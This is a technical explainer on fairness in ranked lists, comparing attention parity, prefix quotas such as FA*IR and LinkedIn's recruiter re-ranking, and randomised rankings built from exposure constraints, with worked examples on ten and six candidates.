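When each group has five items, there are even more ways to reach parity at λ = 0.1, with 40 of the 252 possible placements coming within a percentage point of an even split. A group in positions 1, 4, 5, 8 and 10 gets 49.9% of the attention, and the list is thoroughly mixed. A group in positions 1, 2, 7, 9 and 10 also gets 49.9%, although the other group fills positions 3 to 6. The closest placement, 1, 5, 6, 7 and 8, gives 50.0% with four of the group's items in a row. Sapiezynski and colleagues write that the flat curve requires a list in which the groups are "quite mixed". That is too strong, since lists with long blocks also meet their own definition of parity.

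At λ = 0.5, the block pattern of one A, five B, four A comes closest to parity, splitting attention 51.5% to 48.5%. The first position alone receives 50.0%, so the other four members of the group that holds it must go at the bottom, where they add the least. The same pattern gives an exact 50–50 split at λ = 0.48.

Attention parity does not determine which group should be A. Swapping the labels gives an equally fair list by this standard, but the two lists are very different for the people in them. In the 5:5 list at λ = 0.5, one person gets as much attention as the whole other group. An operator needs another criterion to choose between the lists, and the natural one is relevance, with the top position going to whoever has the highest score.

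When the groups differ in size, parity can determine which group gets position 1. Suppose three of ten items belong to the minority and one of them is in position 1. The minority gets the least attention when its other two items are in positions 9 and 10, but even then its share exceeds 30% once λ is above about 0.22. Above that value, parity therefore requires a majority item in position 1, even if a minority item has the best score.

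If E were the strongest of the ten candidates, with a relevance of 0.99, attention parity at λ = 0.5 would move E from first place to second, because the minority's target is 30% of attention and the first position carries 50%. Under this rule, too much attention for the minority is as bad as too little, and a chart in the paper by Sapiezynski and colleagues has a region marked "unfair to majority". Many people who want fair rankings would find E's demotion perverse. They could avoid it with a one-sided rule, which sets a minimum for the minority's share and no maximum, but then the majority has no protection in lists where the minority ranks high.

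The table collects the closest choices for lists of ten.

| Minority items | Target | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 10% | position 5 (10.1%) | position 3 (12.5%) | position 2 (9.0%) |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 1, 7, 9 (30.1%) or 3, 5, 8 (29.9%) | 2, 5, 6 (29.7%) | 2, 3, 4 (10.0%) |
| 5 of 10 | 50% | 1, 5, 6, 7, 8 (50.0%) and many others | 1, 7, 8, 9, 10 (51.5%) or 2 to 6 (48.5%) | 2 to 6 (10.0%) or 1, 7, 8, 9, 10 (90.0%) |

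### When parity is out of reach

In a short list, parity can fail simply because there are few positions to combine. At λ = 0.5, a single minority item can get 12.5% or 6.3% of the attention, but nothing in between. Longer lists remove this problem because the positions near the bottom have tiny weights that can fill small gaps. But if attention falls steeply enough from one position to the next, some shares can't be reached even in an infinitely long list.

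Some shares of attention are impossible when a position k has more weight than all the positions below it combined. A group with no items in the first k positions gets at most the combined weight of the positions below k. A group with at least one item there gets at least the weight of position k, since no higher position has less weight. No group can get a share between these two amounts.

Now suppose that no position outweighs everything below it. Then every share is reachable, and a simple procedure finds the positions. Starting from the top of the list, it gives the minority each position whose weight is no larger than the unfilled part of the minority's target, and skips the others.

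Each skipped position weighs more than the unfilled part of the target. If the skips continue all the way down, the unfilled part therefore shrinks to zero along with the weights. If the skips stop, the minority gets every position below the last one skipped. Together these positions weigh at least as much as the skipped one, so they would overfill the target. The procedure never overfills the target, so the skips cannot stop.

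Mathematicians have known this condition for over a century. In their survey *Achievement sets*, Głąb and Prus-Wiśniowski (2025) trace the question of which totals a series of numbers can produce to Soichi Kakeya, who published on it in 1914. For an infinite series, the totals fill a whole interval if and only if no term exceeds the sum of those after it (Nowakowski, 2025, *On a new condition implying that an achievement set is a Cantorval*).

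For geometric attention in a long list, position k has weight λ(1 − λ)^(k − 1), and the positions below it have a total weight of (1 − λ)^k. Dividing both by (1 − λ)^(k − 1) reduces the condition to λ ≤ 1 − λ, so it holds at every position when λ is at most 1/2 and at none otherwise.

Kakeya's theorem sets no limit on how many positions a group may take, but a real minority has a fixed number of members. This makes no difference in a long list, because once the minority has filled its target from the top positions, its remaining members can go near the bottom, where they add almost nothing. In a list of ten, the fixed number matters. At λ = 0.5, positions 2, 5, 6, 9 and 10 would give the minority 30.0% of the attention, but there are only three minority candidates to fill them.

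#### The binary case

At λ = 1/2 the weights in a long list are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which are the place values of a binary fraction. The minority's share of attention, written in binary, therefore has a 1 for each position the minority holds and a 0 for the rest. For example, 30% is 0.0100110011… in binary, so a minority with a 30% share goes in positions 2, 5, 6, 9, 10 and so on. The first three are the positions the brute-force search found for the ten candidates.

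| Minority's share | Binary fraction | Minority's positions |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0001100110… | 4, 5, 8, 9, … |
| 20% | 0.0011001100… | 3, 4, 7, 8, … |
| 30% | 0.0100110011… | 2, 5, 6, 9, 10, … |
| 40% | 0.0110011001… | 2, 3, 6, 7, 10, … |
| 50% | 0.1000000000… or 0.0111111111… | 1 alone, or all except 1 |

One half has two binary forms, 0.1000… and 0.0111…, just as 1 equals 0.999… in decimals. They correspond to the two versions of the block pattern, in which one group gets the first position and the other gets every position after it. Shares such as 25% and 75% also have two forms, but most shares have only one. So for a reader with λ = 1/2, a minority of 30% has essentially one fair arrangement near the top of the list, while for a patient reader many arrangements are fair.

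Under the binary rule, a small group may also start far down the list. A minority of 10% first appears in position 4, and a minority of 1% in position 7. The group still gets the right total attention if readers behave as assumed, though this may look like poor treatment to someone who sees only the top three results.

#### Steeper than one half

When λ is above 1/2, no arrangement of the list gives a group a share of attention between 1 − λ and λ. This is the largest gap in the shares a group can receive.

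| Steepness | Shares no group can get | Largest possible miss |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.6 | between 40% and 60% | 10 points |
| λ = 0.7 | between 30% and 70% | 20 points |
| λ = 0.8 | between 20% and 80% | 30 points |
| λ = 0.9 | between 10% and 90% | 40 points |

The miss is largest for two groups of equal size, because they fall in the middle of the gap. It is negligible when λ is just above 1/2, and at λ = 0.51 an even split misses by one percentage point.

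A small minority can sometimes get its target share of attention even when attention is very steep. At λ = 0.9, ten minority items in a list of 100 should get 10%, and positions 2 to 11 give them 10.0%. But there are smaller gaps too. At the same steepness, a group gets at most 1% if it holds neither of the first two positions and at least 9% if it holds one of them, so a 5% minority misses its target by at least four points. As Głąb and Prus-Wiśniowski explain, the reachable totals of any geometric series that falls this fast form a Cantor set, which has gaps at every scale.

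Other attention curves differ further down the list. The truncated Pareto curve with a = 1 also gives the first position half of the attention in a long list, and it just meets the condition. With a = 2, the first position gets 75% and the second 13.9%. Each of these outweighs everything below it, but no later position does, so the reachable shares form a few solid blocks with wide gaps between them. The long tail allows fine adjustments, but a 30% minority still has no fair placement, because the first position takes so much attention that all the others together get only 25%.

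The logarithmic curve hardly ever causes trouble. In a list of ten, the only positions that outweigh everything below them are the last two.

#### More than two groups

For two groups, parity is possible if λ is at most 1/2, but the condition is stricter with more groups. An item from one group must hold the first position, so parity is impossible if that position gets more attention than the largest group's target. With a minority of 30% and a majority of 70%, the first position can therefore get at most 70% of the attention. The limit is a third for three equal groups and a quarter for four.

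These limits are low enough to matter in practice. In Edmonds's data, the first ordinary Google result received 37.4% of the clicks on ordinary results. If clicks are a reasonable guide to attention, no fixed order of those results could give three equal groups a third of the attention each. Two equal groups would not have this problem, because the group with the first result could get the rest of its half from lower results.

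Raj and Ekstrand note that a single ranking often cannot achieve fair exposure, because attention often falls more steeply down the list than relevance does. The remedy is to show different readers different lists, for example by randomizing the order. An employer who prints one shortlist for one recruiter cannot do this, and if the recruiter's attention falls steeply enough, the employer has to decide which group will get too little exposure.

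## Quotas for every top segment of the list

Choosing positions by attention works only if the operator knows roughly how steeply attention falls down the list. A prefix quota doesn't require that estimate. It sets a minimum or maximum number of items from a group in the top k positions, for every k. Three papers from 2017 to 2019 developed the idea, and LinkedIn used one version in the search tool it sells to recruiters.

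### Minimum counts from a coin-toss test

Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues (2017), in *FA\*IR*, derive the minimum counts from a statistical test. The user first chooses the share p that the minority should have, which may come from a law. In Spain, for example, women must make up at least 40% of the candidates in larger voting districts. The method then compares the list with lists made by tossing a biased coin at each position, where the coin picks a minority item with probability p. Such a coin often produces a few majority items in a row, so a few of them at the top prove nothing. A list fails only if it has so few minority items in the top k that the coin would rarely do as badly. The chance of x or fewer minority items in the top k is

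F(x; k, p) = Σ C(k, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(k − i), summed over i from 0 to x

and the list fails if this is at most α, which the paper sets at 10%.

If p is one half, coin flips leave the top three without a minority item 12.5% of the time, so a list may also have none there. For the top four the chance drops to 6.25%, so the first minority item must appear by position 4. The chance of at most one minority item is 10.9% in the top six and 6.25% in the top seven, so the second must appear by position 7. The table gives the latest position at which each minority item may appear.

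| Required share p | First item | Second item | Third item | Fourth item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7 | 12 | 16 | 21 |
| 40% | 5 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| 50% | 4 | 7 | 9 | 12 |

A required share of 30% does not change the order of the ten candidates, because the merit ranking already has E in position 5, H in 8 and J in 10, all earlier than the table requires.

Zehlike and colleagues illustrate the test with search results from XING, a German career site. The top ten for "economist" had one woman, in position 1, and the top ten for "market research analyst" had two men, in positions 2 and 8. With a required share of 40% for the rarer gender, the economist list fails because it has no second woman by position 9, while the analyst list passes. Yet a reader with λ = 0.5 gives the woman in the economist list 50% of the attention and the two men in the analyst list 25% combined.

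To build a list that passes, FA\*IR sorts minority and majority items into two queues, each in order of relevance. At each position, it checks whether the table requires another minority item. If so, it takes the first item in the minority queue. Otherwise, it takes the more relevant of the two queues' first items.

With p set to one half, the ten candidates are ranked A B C E D F H G J I. The minimum counts in the table put E in position 4, H in 7 and J in 9, and the rest are placed by relevance. The list has an nDCG of 0.999, so the quota barely lowers ranking quality. Zehlike and colleagues prove that no other list that meets the minimum counts and keeps each group in order of relevance does better on their own measures of quality, which are based on the worst case of a candidate losing out to a less relevant one.

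They also tested the method on scores from COMPAS, an American tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The 1,000 people with the lowest predicted risk were 25% Black, although Black people made up 51% of the dataset. FA\*IR with p = 0.5 raised the figure to 46% and lowered nDCG only to 0.986, but one person dropped 319 places. The figure is below 50% because the test allows any shortfall that could plausibly be due to chance. An algorithm that puts minority items in the latest permitted positions falls short by the full amount allowed in every list, whereas tossing a coin for each position would sometimes favour the minority.

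### Correcting for repeated tests

FA\*IR tests each top segment of a list, and the list must pass every test. Even lists made by flipping a fair coin therefore fail at a rate higher than α. In the top ten, 6.25% fail at position 4, another 3.1% at position 7 and another 3.5% at position 9, for a total of 12.9%.

The correction lowers the threshold for each test until only 10% of fair lists fail at least one. A program goes through the list in blocks, each ending where the minimum count rises. It tracks the probability of every possible number of minority items, discarding the cases that have already failed, and then searches for the threshold that gives a total failure rate of 10%. For p = 0.5, the threshold is 2.1% in a list of 100 and 0.84% in a list of 1,500. The standard formula for independent tests would give about 0.1% for the list of 100, which is far too lenient because the top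 segments overlap and a list that fails one test will often fail the next.

The correction weakens the guarantee at the top of the list, where readers look most. The first three minority items may appear as late as positions 6, 9 and 12 in a list of 100, and as late as positions 7, 11 and 14 in a list of 1,500.

### Finite pools

A pool of applicants can run out of minority candidates, which coin tosses don't reflect. *hyperFA\*IR* (Cartier van Dissel, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the coin with random draws from the actual pool, without replacement. With three minority candidates among ten, the first draw picks one of them with probability 30%. If the first two draws pick one candidate from each group, the probability for the third is 2/8, or 25%. The number of minority items in the top k then follows the hypergeometric distribution, which varies less than the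 coin's binomial distribution. This makes the test stricter, noticeably so once the top k covers more than about a tenth of the pool.

For the ten candidates, random draws leave the top five without a minority candidate only 8.3% of the time, compared with 16.8% for the coin. Before any correction for repeated tests, the first minority candidate must therefore appear by position 5 instead of position 7, the second by position 8 and the third by position 10. The merit ranking places E, H and J at exactly these positions, so it still passes.

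Cartier van Dissel and colleagues find the corrected threshold by simulation. They shuffle the pool many times and record the lowest test probability at any position in each shuffled list. They set the threshold so that 10% of these lists have a lowest probability at or below it. For a pool of 100 with 30 minority members, the threshold is 1.59%.

The new test also covers the bottom of the list, because in a finite pool, too few minority members in the top k means too many in the rest. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues applied a version that tests for over-representation to a cohort of students ranked by their grades at an elite university. The ranking ran out of women about 70% of the way down, leaving only men at the bottom. The hypergeometric test flagged this, but the binomial test did not.

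### Fixed bounds and overlapping groups

Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi (2017), in *Ranking with Fairness Constraints*, leave the choice of numbers to the user. Their method takes as input the value of placing each item at each position, for example its relevance with the nDCG discount. It also takes a lower bound L and an upper bound U for every group g and every k:

L(k, g) ≤ number of items from group g in the top k ≤ U(k, g)

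The task is to find the list with the highest total value within these bounds. FA\*IR's table is a special case, with lower bounds for one group and no upper bounds.

If every item belongs to exactly one group and there are only upper bounds, a simple procedure finds the best list by going down the positions and filling each with the most valuable remaining item whose group still has room. Lower bounds make the problem harder but still manageable. Celis and colleagues turn it into a network-flow problem, in which each unit of flow carries one item from its group to a position, and the network's capacities and costs enforce the bounds.

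Ranking under quotas is much harder when groups overlap. A candidate who is a woman, Black and over 50 counts toward three upper bounds at once. When items can have three or more such properties, even deciding whether any list satisfies all the upper bounds is NP-hard.

One way around this is an exact method that works when there are few combinations of properties, because items with the same combination differ only in value. Its running time grows roughly as n^q for a list of n positions and q combinations. With two genders and three age groups, q is 6, so there are about a million cases for a list of 10 and a trillion for a list of 100.

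The other method is a fast approximation that needs plenty of suitable items. When items have at most three properties, it guarantees only a fifth of the best possible value. It may also exceed an upper bound by a factor of two, so a ranking limited to three items of one type in the top ten could include six. Celis and colleagues expect much better results than this worst case on ordinary data.

### LinkedIn's recruiter search

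In LinkedIn's version, described by Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019) in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, the number of candidates from each group in the top k must lie between p × k rounded down and p × k rounded up, where p is the group's share of the candidates who match the recruiter's search. A trade-press report, *LinkedIn launches new tools and upgrades products* (Recruiter, 2018), gives the example of a search that matches 6,500 engineers, 40% of them women. The recruiter would see 40% women on each page.

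The algorithm, DetGreedy, fills one position at a time. If any group is about to fall below its minimum, it takes the highest-scoring candidate from such a group. Otherwise it takes the highest-scoring candidate from any group that is still below its maximum. With a target of 30%, the ten candidates are ranked A B C E D F H G I J, with minority candidates in positions 4, 7 and 10.

Geyik and colleagues prove that DetGreedy always meets the minimums with up to three groups, but it can fail with four or more. Because it favours high scores, it may put off several groups until their minimums all rise at the same position, where it can place only one candidate. In their simulations, its lists had the highest ranking quality of the fairness algorithms tested. They also offer a slower method that can revise earlier placements and always meets the minimums.

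In 2018 LinkedIn ran a three-week experiment in which a random half of several hundred thousand recruiters saw re-ranked results. Re-ranking raised the share of searches that met the minimum for every gender from 33% to 95%. LinkedIn also measured skew, the natural logarithm of a group's actual share divided by its target share. A group at half its target has a skew of −0.69, though the paper's own example gives −0.3, which is the base-10 logarithm. For the worse-off gender in the top 100, average skew went from −0.259 to −0.011, equivalent to going from 77% to 99% of the target share.

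The numbers of messages that recruiters sent and that candidates accepted did not change significantly, which suggests that recruiters found the new lists about as useful as the old ones. LinkedIn extended the re-ranking to all users of the tool. Geyik and colleagues do not report messages by gender, so it is unclear whether women received more.

LinkedIn's later statements put less emphasis on quotas. MIT Technology Review (2021) still described a separate algorithm that ensured a representative gender mix in the recommendations. Fortune (2022) reported that the company launched Diversity Nudges the following year, which notify recruiters when a talent pool is unbalanced by gender. In *Improve Gender Representation in Your Candidate Pools with These Diversity Features*, LinkedIn assured recruiters that it had always done its best to give them representative results.

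*Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (2023), a framework by LinkedIn researchers, separates equal treatment by AI from the fairness of the product as a whole. Equal treatment includes checks such as predictive parity, which tests whether a given score means the same chance of success for every group. The framework places the nudges under product fairness.

Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) audited the search tool in *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*. They collected about 26,000 candidates from 78 searches on Recruiter Lite, a cheaper version of the product, and inferred gender mostly from first names. In nearly every search with an almost complete list, the first 25 places had too few women, and the gap had largely disappeared by about rank 75. At every page break up to rank 100, average skew in the twelve searches with the most complete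 lists was significantly worse than LinkedIn's −0.011.

Behzad and colleagues conclude that LinkedIn probably still uses some form of gender-aware re-ranking, because the gap shrinks further down the list. This is weak evidence, since a group's running share must approach its overall share as any list nears its end, and several of these lists had fewer than 200 candidates. The gap at the top is more informative because it is larger than the 2019 rule allows. Under that rule, women should never be a whole candidate short, so the gap in the top 25 should be less than four percentage points. LinkedIn has therefore either changed the rule or applied it to a different pool or to gender data that differ from the auditors' guesses.

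### The attention that quotas deliver

The table gives the minority's attention share in lists of ten that meet the various quotas.

| List | Minority positions | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merit ranking | 5, 8, 10 | 23.4% | 3.6% | 0.009% |
| FA\*IR, p = 30%, lowest positions that pass | 7, 9, 10 | 20.7% | 1.1% | under 0.001% |
| FA\*IR, p = 50%, lowest positions that pass | 4, 7, 9 | 26.0% | 7.2% | 0.09% |
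| LinkedIn's rule, p = 30%, lowest positions | 4, 7, 10 | 25.3% | 7.1% | 0.09% |
| LinkedIn's rule, p = 30%, highest positions | 1, 4, 7 | 34.7% | 57.1% | 90.1% |

For a patient reader, LinkedIn's rule keeps the minority's share of attention within five percentage points of 30%. For a hurried reader, the share can be anywhere from 7.1% to 57.1%, depending on the candidates' scores. It is likely to be near the lower end, since quotas exist mainly for groups with lower scores. FA\*IR does no better, even when its required minority share is one half, well above the minority's actual 30%.

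A short calculation gives the general limit. Let c(k) be the number of minority items in the top k and w(k) the attention weight of position k, with w(n + 1) = 0. The minority's attention share is then

Σ c(k) × (w(k) − w(k + 1)), summed over k from 1 to n

In the sum of (w(k) − w(k + 1)) × c(k), an item in position j adds one to c(j) and to every later count. It therefore adds the differences from k = j onward, which total its own weight, w(j). If c(k) were exactly p × k for every k, the sum would be p, which is attention parity. Under LinkedIn's rule, c(k) falls short of p × k by less than one item, if at all, so the sum falls short of p by less than Σ (w(k) − w(k + 1)), which is w(1). Any excess over p is also less than w(1).

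If the attention curve never rises, a quota that keeps every count within one item of its target also keeps the attention share within w(1) of its target. With the logarithmic curve and a list of 100, the first position has about 5% of the attention, so the quota comes close to parity. With λ = 0.5, the margin is 50 percentage points, so the quota guarantees a 30% minority no attention. This bound does not apply to FA\*IR, because its minimums fall further behind the target as k grows. For p = 0.5, it requires only four minority items in the top twelve, when half would be six.

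Even the most regular possible list leaves a gap. Suppose two equal groups alternate strictly, so that one takes the odd positions and the other the even ones. Every top segment is then as balanced as whole numbers allow. But in each pair of neighbouring positions, the lower one gets 1 − λ times the attention of the upper one. The group placed second therefore gets a share of

(1 − λ) / ((1 − λ) + 1) = (1 − λ) / (2 − λ)

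This is 47.4% at λ = 0.1, 33.3% at λ = 0.5 and 9.1% at λ = 0.9.

A list chosen for attention parity can also break a quota. At λ = 0.5, the list closest to attention parity has the minority in positions 2, 5 and 6, but LinkedIn's rule allows at most two minority candidates in the top six. For the patient reader, placing the minority in positions 3, 5 and 8 satisfies both attention parity and LinkedIn's rule.

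### Why count at all?

Anyone who knows the group labels can check a quota by counting, without estimating attention. Given a table of minimum counts, a program can check whether a list satisfies FA\*IR in a single pass. This matters for outside audits because Behzad and colleagues could count women in each top segment, but only LinkedIn has the click data needed to estimate an attention curve. Geyik and colleagues add that proportional representation is simpler to explain than a rule based on statistical tests. For example, a recruiter who learns that a talent pool is 40% women can expect the same mix in the top results.

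Quotas also suit readers who stop at different points. Someone who reads the first k CVs with equal care and then stops gives each group attention in proportion to its number of CVs among those k. A quota for every k therefore works for all such readers, except those who stop after the first few names, where rounding matters most. This reading pattern fits a recruiter who works through a hundred CVs much better than someone who clicks the first search result.

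Both approaches require group labels, but these are often guesses. Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2022), in *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes*, assume that the operator knows only the probability that each item belongs to each group. They limit the expected number of items from each group in the top k, and loosen the limits by a factor of roughly 1 + 1/√k, which is larger for short segments because chance errors matter more there. If every candidate is equally likely to belong to either of two groups, the top two will come from the same group half the time, no matter how the algorithm ranks the candidates.

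Mehrotra and Vishnoi extend this method to position-weighted bounds, which apply to the total weight of a group's positions in the top k, whereas ordinary quotas apply to the number of its items. If the weights are attention weights, the bound for the whole list directly limits the group's share of attention, and the bounds for shorter segments limit its share of attention from readers who stop early.

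Suppose λ = 0.5 and the minority takes positions 2, 5 and 6. From position 2 onwards, its share of cumulative attention stays between 26.7% and 33.3%. If the minority instead takes positions 4, 7 and 10, which satisfy LinkedIn's quota, its share never exceeds 7.2%. No such bound can hold at position 1, because one candidate has all the attention so far. Setting the weights also requires an estimate of λ, which ordinary quotas don't need.

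## Rankings drawn at random to meet an attention target

When attention falls steeply down the list, a randomised ranking can give a group a share of attention that no single list can. At λ = 0.9, the three minority candidates get at least 90% of a reader's attention if one of them is first, and at most 10% otherwise. Suppose the program shows E first to 26% of recruiters and second, behind A, to the other 74%. The minority's expected share is then 0.26 × 90% + 0.74 × 9%, or about 30%. If the other recruiters saw the merit ranking unchanged, E would have to be first for a third of all recruiters to give the minority the same share.

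By adjusting these probabilities, a program can give a group any share of attention between the lowest and highest possible with a single list. At λ = 0.9, the range runs from almost 0% to 99.9%, without the gaps that single lists leave. Three equal groups can each get a third of the attention if they take turns at the top, however steeply attention falls with position.

The example is fair to the minority as a group but gives most of its members very little attention. E gets nearly all of the 30%, A gets 69%, and the other eight candidates share about 1%.

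### A table of probabilities

Ten candidates can appear in 3,628,800 different orders, and a randomised ranking assigns a probability to each. To avoid listing them all, Singh and Joachims use a table with one row per candidate and one column per position, which has only 100 entries for ten candidates. Entry P(i, j) is the probability that candidate i appears in position j. Every row and every column adds up to 1, because each candidate gets exactly one position and each position holds exactly one candidate.

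The table contains everything needed to calculate expected exposure and expected ranking quality. With w(j) as the attention weight of position j and u(i) as the relevance of candidate i,

exposure of i = Σ P(i, j) × w(j), summed over all positions j

expected quality = Σ u(i) × exposure of i, summed over all candidates i

Both are linear in the entries of P, so the best table can be found by linear programming, a standard technique for maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. The program maximises expected quality while requiring that each row and column adds up to 1, that no entry is negative, and that the ranking meets a fairness requirement, which must also be linear. Attention parity requires that the average exposure of the minority minus that of the majority is zero.

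With one constraint of this kind, the solution adds the same bonus to every minority candidate's relevance, sorts by the new scores, and uses a lottery to break any ties the bonus has created. At λ = 0.9, a bonus of 0.20 raises E from 0.75 to 0.95, level with A, and the lottery puts E first 26% of the time. The candidates' average relevance, weighted by the recruiter's attention, falls from 0.944 to 0.889, a loss of 5.8%.

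### Six applicants

The six-applicant example from Singh and Joachims shows how the program turns a table back into lists. The paper gives the applicants' relevance as 0.80 to 0.75 in one place and 0.81 to 0.76 in another, but the gains it reports can be reproduced only with 0.82, 0.81 and 0.80 for the men and 0.79, 0.78 and 0.77 for the women, using natural logarithms in the discount. The calculations below use these values.

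Under the merit ranking, average exposure, computed with base-2 logarithms, is 0.71 for the men and 0.39 for the women. No single order of the six people splits attention evenly between the groups. The closest order gives one group positions 1, 5 and 6, which receive 52.7% of the attention.

A bonus of 0.03 puts each woman level with one of the men. This table is one of the best solutions under equal average exposure.

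| Applicant | Relevance | Pos. 1 | Pos. 2 | Pos. 3 | Pos. 4 | Pos. 5 | Pos. 6 | Expected share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man 1 | 0.82 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24.7% |
| Woman 1 | 0.79 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24.7% |
| Man 2 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | 14.1% |
| Woman 2 | 0.78 | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | 14.1% |
| Man 3 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ | 11.2% |
| Woman 3 | 0.77 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ | 11.2% |

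Both groups now have an average exposure of 0.55, and discounted gain falls from 3.8193 to 3.8031, or 0.4%. Within each group, the first applicant still gets more than twice as much attention as the third, although their relevance is only 0.02 higher. Singh and Joachims acknowledge this problem and suggest adding constraints for further groups, which at the extreme would make each applicant a separate group.

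To show anyone a list, the program must convert the table into complete orders. The Birkhoff–von Neumann decomposition does this in rounds. In each round, the program picks a list whose placements all have a probability above zero in the table, gives it the largest probability the table allows, and subtracts that amount from the cells it used, until every cell is zero. A theorem by Garrett Birkhoff guarantees that such a list exists in each round. In the example, the program can start with man, woman, man, woman, man, woman and give this list a probability of one half. The same pattern starting with a woman gets the other half.

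A random ranking of six applicants never needs to mix more than 26 lists, and one of ten applicants never needs more than 82. In practice far fewer are enough, because there is always a best solution that uses at most one more list than there are fairness constraints. Parity between two groups therefore needs at most two lists, and parity among three groups needs at most three.

The decomposition isn't unique, and the choice affects how fair each list is. In the two alternating lists, the group that goes first gets 57.1% of the attention. The program could instead use man, woman, woman, man, woman, man and the same list with men and women swapped. These two lists produce the same table, so every applicant's expected exposure and the expected gain are unchanged, but the group that goes first gets 54.1%.

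Finally, the program draws one of the lists at random for each reader. Singh and Joachims recommend basing the draw on the reader's identity, so that a reader who repeats a search sees the same order.

They also tried equal exposure on 25 news articles from two sources. The merit ranking had no article from the smaller source above position 5. The fair ranking put one in position 1 or 2, and the order below that was almost the same in every draw. Long lists need little randomness because they have many positions with small attention weights, which can be used to adjust a group's share.

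### Exposure, relevance and clicks

Equal average exposure is the same as attention parity. The second constraint requires each group's average exposure to be proportional to its average relevance. Under the merit ranking, the men get 1.75 times as much exposure per unit of relevance as the women. The men's average relevance is 0.81 and the women's is 0.78, so the men's proportional share of the attention is 50.9%. The alternating lists give them this share if 57% of the lists start with a man.

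The third constraint replaces exposure with expected clicks (exposure times relevance) and requires each group's average clicks to be proportional to its average relevance. Clicks already rise with relevance when exposure is equal, so if relevance didn't vary within each group, the constraint would amount to equal average exposure.

The differences between the three are easier to see when relevance varies widely. The table compares the original applicants with a second set, in which the women's relevance is only 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01.

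| Constraint | Gain, similar relevance | Loss | Gain, very different relevance | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8193 | | 2.532 | |
| Equal average exposure | 3.8031 | 0.4% | 1.991 | 21.4% |
| Exposure in proportion to relevance | 3.8044 | 0.4% | impossible | |
| Clicks in proportion to relevance | 3.8031 | 0.4% | 2.115 | 16.5% |

In the second set, equal exposure puts a nearly irrelevant applicant first in half the lists, and the click constraint does so in 46%. The loss can be much larger. Singh and Joachims point out that equal exposure drives the list's usefulness towards zero if every relevant item is in one group and the other group keeps growing.

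Exposure in proportion to relevance fails for the opposite reason. The women's proportional share would be 2.4%, but no order of the six gives them so little, because the logarithmic curve gives even the bottom three positions 35.5% of the attention. The paper suggests adding more men, or applicants from neither group, which would widen the range of possible shares.

If the scores are trustworthy, the second constraint is the most sensible of the three, because it does little harm when groups are similar and doesn't promote irrelevant items when they differ. The linear programme takes relevance as given, so it doesn't test whether the scores are accurate.

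### Expected exposure as a yardstick

Diaz and colleagues use expected exposure to evaluate rankers. They hold that, for a given query, items of the same relevance should have equal expected exposure. The target is each item's expected exposure under an ideal ranker, which sorts items by relevance grade and shuffles them within each grade.

Suppose the recruiter considers A to E qualified and F to J unqualified. At λ = 0.5, the top five positions carry 97% of the attention, so each qualified candidate should expect 19.4% and each unqualified one 0.6%. The measure adds up the squared gaps between actual and target exposure. Shuffling A to E in the top five positions and F to J below them scores 0, the best possible. The merit ranking scores 0.146, because A gets 50% and E gets 3.1%. Shuffling all ten candidates scores 0.088, which is better than the merit ranking even though the shuffle ignores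 qualifications.

That result shows why a single total is not enough. Diaz and colleagues split the total into two parts: how unevenly the ranker spreads exposure, and how much of it goes to relevant items. The full shuffle does best on the first part and poorly on the second. They then vary the amount of randomness and summarise the trade-off by the area under the resulting curve.

To vary the randomness, they use the Plackett–Luce model, which fills the positions by lottery, starting from the top. Each remaining candidate's chance of being drawn is proportional to their score raised to a power α. When α is 0, every order is equally likely, and as α grows, the lists approach the merit ranking. When α is 1, A is first 13.1% of the time and a minority candidate is first 25.5% of the time. If a reader looks only at the first name, each candidate's expected exposure is then exactly proportional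 to their relevance.

Diaz and colleagues compared this lottery, Plackett–Luce, with one that swaps random pairs of items regardless of score. Plackett–Luce gave relevant items more exposure at every level of evenness. A conventional evaluation metric computed from the original fixed list was the same for both methods, because both start from that list.

The measure also works for groups by adding up exposure within each group and comparing the totals with a group target. Depending on the target, it corresponds to one of the three constraints above.

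### Training rankers for exposure

The linear programme adjusts existing scores and must be solved for each query. A ranker can instead learn scores that produce fair exposure when used in the lottery. Diaz and colleagues trained neural networks this way on 10,000 web queries. Compared with ordinary training, this raised the area under the trade-off curve from 0.229 to 0.238 for exposure of individual pages and from 0.112 to 0.178 for parity between groups. The groups were three bands of PageRank, a score based on links between web pages, so the experiment shows that the method works technically but gives little evidence about groups of people.

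Training is difficult because learning algorithms need gradual changes, but a small change in a score either leaves the order unchanged or makes an item jump to a new position. Oosterhuis and colleagues get around this by drawing sample lists to estimate how each item's exposure would respond to a change in the scores. A programmer can then write any fairness goal as a formula based on exposure, often in about three lines of code. An earlier algorithm that computes these responses with a custom formula became unstable during Oosterhuis and colleagues' long training runs.

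The paper found no meaningful differences between the new method and a simpler baseline on its three fairness goals, so the new method's benefit is convenience. An addendum reports a mistake in the derivation, which overlooked that an item may be left out altogether when a list shows only the top ten. The addendum includes corrected code, but the paper's experiments use the faulty version.

*Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness* (2025) adds a penalty during training for unequal exposure between two groups in the top K positions. This suits interfaces that show only a few results, but the penalty does not address fairness below position K.

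*Hidden Disparities in Ranking* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) studies fairness between groups of readers, such as men and women looking for jobs. It measures how much exposure a ranking gives to the offers that interest each person, compared with the best possible ranking. It mixes whole ranking programs rather than lists. Measured by exposure, the quality of a mixture is the average of the quality of its parts, so a standard optimisation method can find the best mixture exactly.

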